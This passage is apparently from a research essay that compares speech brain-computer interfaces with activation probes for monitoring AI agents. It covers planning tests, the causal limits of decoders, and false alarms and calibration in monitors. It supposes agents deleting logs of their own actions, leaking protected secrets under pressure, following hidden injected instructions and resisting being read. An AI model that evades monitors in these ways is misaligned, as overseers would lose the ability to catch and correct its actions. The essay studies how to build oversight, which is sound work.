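where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and let the model continue. A feature counts as planning if this changes the next token, changes at least one other token on the way, and removes the later word from the output. If a feature matters only immediately before the later word, the model is improvising.

They applied this test to the carrot couplet, which Gemma-2-2B completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, when the model seemed to combine the required sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

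On programming tasks, the same model sometimes did plan. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature already promoted the "1" that came eight tokens later. With this feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its tests.

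The team examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left cases undecided when suppression produced nonsense, or when the later word already appeared in the prompt, since the model might only have been attending to it. A version of the model without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, it was preparing two formulas, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the right answer. So a model can have a plan in this sense without being committed to it.

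Read literally, the definition is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's because it requires changes to at least two earlier words. It would reject the "accountant" case, where "an" is the only word before the noun. But it is also looser, because it doesn't require the original earlier words to suit the later one. If suppressing a feature pushes the model into a completely different program, the later word may vanish and the earlier ones may change only because the program is different.

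This partly explains why Gemma-2-2B can fail the test on a couplet even though Maar and colleagues report planning in models with half as many parameters. Nainani's team also tested only one couplet in detail, so the result shows that this model can rhyme without planning, but not that it always does.

### What a working speech BCI shows about causes

T12's decoder could turn activity in area 6v into sentences, so that activity evidently carries information about what she is trying to say. This doesn't show that the activity causes her attempts to speak. A decoder could work whether the cells near the electrodes send commands to her mouth, receive a copy of commands from elsewhere, or respond to the feeling of movement.

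The distinction matters for claims about planning. Krasa and colleagues could decode the third consonant of a nonsense word before the person attempted it. The experimenters had chosen the word at random, so they can be confident that their cue led to both the neural activity and the later attempt. But the cue could have produced the attempt by another route, with the recorded activity playing no part:

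$$\text{cue} \rightarrow \text{recorded activity} \rightarrow \text{speech} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{recorded activity} \leftarrow \text{cue} \rightarrow \text{speech}$$

Ma and Rui found something very like the second arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B. The first line of the couplet left information about the rhyme at the line break, where a probe could read it, but the model's choice of rhyme depended on that line's last word. They could establish this only because they could change the activation at the line break and rerun the model.

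Animal research has the same difficulty. Sion describes recordings from rats that paused where a maze divided. Activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, briefly represented places ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along another. The rat seemed to be considering its options, but the recordings alone can't show whether this activity influenced its choice.

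Researchers can sometimes intervene in a human brain. For example, surgeons can stop a patient's speech with an electric current. This is closer to damaging a whole layer of a language model than to replacing one activation, so it doesn't show whether a particular pattern represented the next word. Removing the motor-intent dimension changed the recordings, not the brain activity itself.

To do the equivalent of activation patching, researchers would let T12 prepare to say "cup", replace the relevant activity with the pattern for "cub", and see which word she attempted. To test for backward planning, they would also have to let her choose her own sentence and check whether the words before "cup" changed to fit "cub".

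## What the comparison implies for monitors that look for plans

Developers usually monitor an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software, by having a second model review its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the British government's tests of unreleased models, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. For example, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A plan monitor would look for plans for harmful actions in the model's activations, where the unwritten reasoning takes place.

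Suppose an agent is tidying up a server and is about to delete the log files that record its own actions. The case for using a plan monitor to prevent this rests on five premises:

1. The model represents the deletion before carrying it out.
2. A decoder can name the action.
3. The decoder still works in situations unlike its training examples.
4. What the decoder reads helps to cause the deletion.
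5. The model doesn't act against being read.

### Something to read before the action

T12's area 6v held information about the next word before she attempted it, but little about the words after that. Some language models represent the rhyme that will end the next line while they are still at the line break, but probes couldn't read the exact wording of ordinary text eight tokens ahead. This evidence supports monitors that warn shortly before an output better than monitors that warn long before it.

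Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested how early a probe could detect a harmful action. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, and was told never to share it. A second agent kept asking for it, for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refused several times before giving in. A linear probe read the first agent's activations at the last token of the prompt, before that agent wrote anything. When two calls to Qwen3-32B came from the same scenario and round and only one leaked the secret, the probe scored the leaking call higher 98% of the time. It was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether the agent would ever leak.

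If an activation warning comes only when the model is about to write a command, reading the command would be enough for many actions, because software can hold it back until a monitor has checked it. An activation warning is more useful when the text doesn't reveal the harm, or when other agents can read a message as soon as it appears. In Raghav's development episodes, 44% of Qwen's leaks were in an ordinary reply at the end of a turn, which a filter on commands would never examine. But a filter on all output would have caught them, because each secret was a fixed string of characters.

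Longer warnings are possible for some failures. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues trained probes to predict when a model would get stuck repeating itself (*Detection Is Not Early Warning*, 2026). The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began in two of the three models, and after it began in the third. The models presumably didn't plan to get stuck, so the probes may have picked up conditions that make a loop likely. A monitor for harmful actions might also get its earliest warnings from risky conditions, before the model has prepared any particular action.

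### A name for the action

Speech BCIs are most accurate with a short list of words, and probes work best when researchers specify what to look for. Verbalisers can describe anything, but they often fill gaps with guesses. The evidence therefore supports monitors that pick a planned action from a list more than monitors that describe it freely.

A list contains only the harms that somebody thought of. If it includes deleting files and sharing passwords, a monitor could miss an agent that is about to change the dates in the logs. Free descriptions can help extend the list, as when they led Anthropic's researchers to the training data behind Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. Adding an item may also take little data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a few examples of the target behaviour can be enough to train a useful probe if there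 are many examples of ordinary behaviour. But part of this evidence comes from detecting spam, which is a simple concept for current models, and the paper warns that its methods may fail on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

A decoder can also identify an action correctly without indicating whether it is harmful. Raghav's probe raised alarms even when the agent had permission to disclose the information, so it mostly detected upcoming disclosures rather than rule violations. Deleting log files can likewise be routine maintenance. A plan monitor would therefore have to combine the decoded action with information about what the agent is allowed to do, which developers can take from the agent's instructions.

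### Situations nobody has tested

Decoders transfer best after some calibration. A speech BCI trained on other people needed fewer than 200 sentences from a new user, and each day's recordings require small corrections. Probes for language models can work on new kinds of prompts without new data, as the deception probes did, but their alarm thresholds transfer less reliably.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether an alarm threshold set on one group of tasks still works on new ones. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B read material that contained a hidden malicious instruction, and a monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow it. Gao set the threshold to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases. On new tasks, the false alarm rate was 18.7% for a monitor that used activations, 20% for one that combined activations with text, and 20% for one that used only text.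 Because the text-only monitor had the same problem, the change of tasks probably caused the extra false alarms, rather than something peculiar to activations.

A plan monitor may matter most in situations that have never occurred, and developers can't calibrate it on those. They can partly make up for this by testing on varied situations and leaving whole categories out of training. Raghav trained probes on five scenarios and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six, and the probes still ranked calls correctly 96% of the time for Qwen. But all six scenarios had the same basic structure, with a colleague asking for a protected value.

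A better probe design can help too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. One standard design missed 88% of the requests the researchers hid in very long prompts. A design that used the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 3%, also without training on long prompts. The researchers knew that length would be a problem and could design for it, which isn't possible for a change nobody has anticipated.

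### Reading a cause or a by-product

Recordings from speech BCIs can't show that the decoded activity causes speech. In language models, researchers can test whether the decoded activations affect the output. When they replaced the information that probes could read at the line break, the rhyme changed in only some models.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar gap for false statements. Probes could detect from the activations that a model was likely to state something untrue, but steering didn't correct the error in any of the seven models tested. This shows that a direction that works for detection may be useless for control. It doesn't prove that the models didn't use the information the probes used, since the researchers may have added the wrong vector or added it in the wrong place.

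An alarm doesn't have to detect the cause of an action, though. A falling barometer can warn of a storm without causing it, and a probe could warn of a deletion from activity that merely accompanies the decision. The fourth premise is therefore necessary for a system that prevents the action by changing the activations, but not for one that stops the agent and calls a person.

A probe that relies on a by-product may fail without anyone noticing, because the by-product may not always accompany the action. Suppose the probe responds to the idea of secrecy, which accompanied every deletion of logs in the training examples. It would then miss an agent that deletes logs because it has misread its instructions. A probe that reads something the model uses to choose the action is more likely to detect both secretive and mistaken deletions.

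### Cooperation and resistance

A speech BCI depends on its user's help. If T12 had silently attempted different words from those on the screen, the network would have learned the wrong associations.

People can also resist a decoder on purpose. Participants defeated Tang's fMRI decoder by telling themselves a different story, and Doctrow reports that naming and imagining animals worked too. They needed no equipment or knowledge of how the decoder worked.

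A person could also resist before any decoding began, by refusing to spend the hours in the scanner needed to train a decoder. A decoder trained on someone else wouldn't have worked on them. Tang and Huth's later decoder weakens that protection, although a new person still has to spend some time in the scanner.

People may have more control over decoders that read speech movements than over decoders that read meaning. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that the brain signals for these movements mostly accompany deliberate attempts to speak, whereas a decoder of meaning can pick up language a person does not want to communicate. But in the experiments on inner speech, imagined words also left traces in motor cortex. The same experiments produced two safeguards, which Kunz and colleagues call "initial explorations".

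A language model can't refuse to be recorded, but training or instructions can change what its activations reveal, even if it has nothing like an intention to hide. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Another difference is that T12's training labels recorded what she was trying to say, even when the decoder got it wrong, whereas a model's output records only what the model did. If a monitor warns that an agent will delete the logs and the agent doesn't, researchers will count a false alarm, even though the agent may have prepared the deletion and then switched to something else. Card's team could settle such cases by asking their participant, but a model's answer to the same question would be much weaker evidence.

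Tests on models that don't resist may therefore be poor evidence of how well a monitor works on a model that does, which is where it matters most. The fMRI result makes this worry more serious, but resisting may be harder for an agent than for the people in the scanner. They could ignore the story because they didn't have to do anything with it. An agent that deletes the log files has to compute the command at some point, so its activations must contain the necessary information by then.

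That information may not be in the place or form that a particular probe was trained to detect, so the reply doesn't successfully defend the premise. Of the five premises, this one has the least support from either field. Developers would be unwise to give an agent more access because they have a plan monitor, at least until they have tested the monitor on models that don't cooperate.

### Monitors in use and under test

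Companies already use activation monitors, but the monitors with published error rates don't look for plans. Google's deployed probes draw on work by Kramár and colleagues, whose probes check the user's prompt for harmful intent before the model answers. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It did worse on harder material, raising false alarms on 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. It also missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of a conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story.

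Anthropic's production monitors use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company has also used such tools in investigations, including an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. An auditor has time for such checks, but a monitor may have to decide within seconds whether to stop an agent.

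The following results come from monitors that use activations, sometimes combined with text. The false alarm rates are calculated over different units, including single prompts, single model calls and groups of ten attempts at a task, so they can't be used to rank the monitors.

| Study | What the monitor had to detect | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Short requests for help with cyberattacks | 91% | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts |
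| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Deception in a response already written | 95–99% | 1% of ordinary conversations |
| Raghav | A leak in the reply about to be written | 82% | Threshold set for 5% of harmless calls |
| Gao | A coming refusal | 72% | 2.4% of requests |
| Gao | A prompt about a high-stakes situation | 64% | 0.7% of prompts |
| Gao | An agent about to follow a hidden instruction | 2 of 38 cases | None in 75 cases |

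Only Raghav's monitor and Gao's last one predict a harmful action before it happens, and their results are very different. Raghav's leak probe had a narrower task, because it looked for one kind of disclosure under one kind of pressure, while Gao's agents faced hidden instructions with many possible goals.

Gao's study also shows that a probe can have a good overall score and still be useless as an alarm. Another version of the probe for hidden instructions averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.92 for individual attempts, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases. This can happen when a few harmless examples have the highest scores. They hardly affect the AUC, but a threshold that avoids false alarms has to be above them, and most harmful examples then fall below it.

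How much activations help also varies. In Gao's tests, adding them to a text-only monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes prompts and from 61% to 72% for refusals, but didn't help with hidden instructions. Raghav's probe caught far more leaks than an untrained text monitor, which caught 26% at a similar rate of false alarms. But a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same labelled calls as the probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with the probe's 0.98. Most of the probe's advantage over the untrained monitor therefore came from labelled examples, not from access to activations.

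Cost is another reason to use activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified prompts from their text, missed the same share of short attacks as Google's selected probe and raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts. But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the monitored model had already computed the activations.

### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful plans are rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 involves a harmful plan, and that a monitor detects 90% of these plans and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless responses. In 100,000 responses there would be 10 harmful plans and 99,990 harmless responses:

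| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plan | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless response | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

The probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

where $b$ is the base rate (the share of responses with a harmful plan), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Perfect detection would add just one true alarm. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms from about 1,000 to 10, so nearly half of all alarms would be genuine.

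The original monitor is still useful. After an alarm, a harmful plan is about 90 times as likely as before, which justifies a second check but is weak grounds for shutting down the agent. If a second monitor made errors independently of the first and confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about eight true and ten false alarms would remain. In Google's tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. In Raghav's tests, a second check of the text didn't solve the false alarm problem.

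Agents make false alarms a worse problem because the alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do over the tokens of a long text. Gao calculates that at a 5% false alarm rate per check, 20 independent checks produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. This explains why stopping the agent at any alarm would have interrupted most of Raghav's harmless episodes. Developers therefore need to set the limit on false alarms per task, because a false alarm interrupts the task.

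The safeguards for speech BCIs have had far smaller tests. For the imagined keyword, only 40 trials could have revealed a false alarm. To be 95% confident that a false alarm rate is below $\alpha$, researchers need at least

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

independent harmless tests without a single false alarm. That is 59 tests for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The 40 keyword trials therefore couldn't have ruled out a rate of 5%, even with no errors, and in the example above that rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Gao ran into the same limit with an agent that used a web browser. There were only 23 independent harmless examples for setting the threshold, so the procedure set none and the monitor raised no alarms at all.

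Harmful responses from a language model are scarcer and harder to collect than harmless ones. Raghav's 82% comes from 38 leaking calls. Even if those calls were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 91%. So a company could know its monitor's false alarm rate very precisely but have only a rough idea of how many harmful plans the monitor misses.

### Practices for a plan monitor

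In their review of speech BCIs, Khajehnejad and colleagues ask researchers to report a system's accuracy along with how well it works across sessions, how much calibration it needs, how quickly it responds and how it guards against unintended decoding. Plan monitors need similar tests. Researchers have tried some of the practices below on language models, and the others are inferences from the comparison with BCIs.

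The first is to start with a short list of named harms, such as deleting logs, sharing a password or copying files to an outside computer. Each should have its own examples and threshold, and the monitor should have a "none of these" option. Researchers have tested probes for single named behaviours on models, but the idea that a short list would work better than a long one for harmful plans is inferred from the BCI results with 50 and 125,000 words. Even a short list increases false alarms. Ten independent probes, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would together flag nearly 10% of harmless responses, so each probe needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

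Developers should also report the monitor's score with and without its language prior. For a probe, they should compare it with a text classifier trained on the same labelled examples and given the text up to the same point. For a verbaliser, they should ask the same question without the activation and run the other controls for guessing. Both kinds of test exist for language models, and Raghav's word-frequency classifier shows why an untrained text monitor isn't a sufficient comparison. If the text-only monitor does as well, the activations may still be worth using because they take less compute, but the developer shouldn't describe the alarms as evidence of hidden reasoning.

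Lead time means little unless the false alarm rate is fixed, since a monitor that raises constant alarms will always be early. De Negri and colleagues have tested a suitable procedure on repetition loops:

1. Mark the token at which the failure begins in each failed response.
2. On separate validation data, set the threshold so that alarms occur in no more than, say, 5% of normal responses.
3. Apply this threshold to new responses and record where each first alarm occurs.
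4. Compare the results with alarms at random positions, which will sometimes come early by luck.

Their results show why the last two steps matter. A rule that flagged a response only when it reached the maximum length had an almost perfect AUC, because every loop ran to that limit, but it could never warn of a loop in advance. For one model, their probes had an AUC above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times the share of tokens just before a loop that the probe at the worst layer did.

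Extending this method to harmful plans would make its first step harder. A loop has a clear first token, but an agent may prepare to delete logs by listing files, checking permissions and writing a script. The developer would have to decide which of these actions counts as the start of the harm. A practical choice is the last moment when stopping the agent would still prevent the damage.

Developers should recalibrate the monitor for each new version of a model, much as a speech BCI adjusts to a new day. They could run a fixed set of harmless tasks through the new version and reset the threshold, then run known examples of each harm to check that the monitor still catches them. The known examples matter as much as the harmless tasks, because a probe that no longer detects anything would also have a very low false alarm rate. If the monitor catches fewer examples than before, a new threshold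 may not be enough and the probe may need retraining. This routine is largely an inference from BCIs. Evidence from models shows why it is needed, because Gao's false alarm rate nearly doubled on new tasks even though the model hadn't changed.

The last practice, causal checks on a sample of alarms, has no equivalent for people with speech BCIs. In an isolated copy of the agent's environment, researchers could rerun the task from just before the alarm, remove or replace the representation that triggered it, and see whether the agent still deletes the files. They should also try random changes of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance might stop the deletion. Hanna and Ameisen ran this kind of test on plans for articles and nouns, and other teams have done so for rhymes and short programs. Using it to check alarms about harmful actions extrapolates from that work. If the agent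 still deletes the files, the representation may be a by-product that doesn't cause the deletion, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Repeating the test at several layers and positions would help distinguish these explanations, but it takes many runs, so developers could do it for only a small share of alarms.
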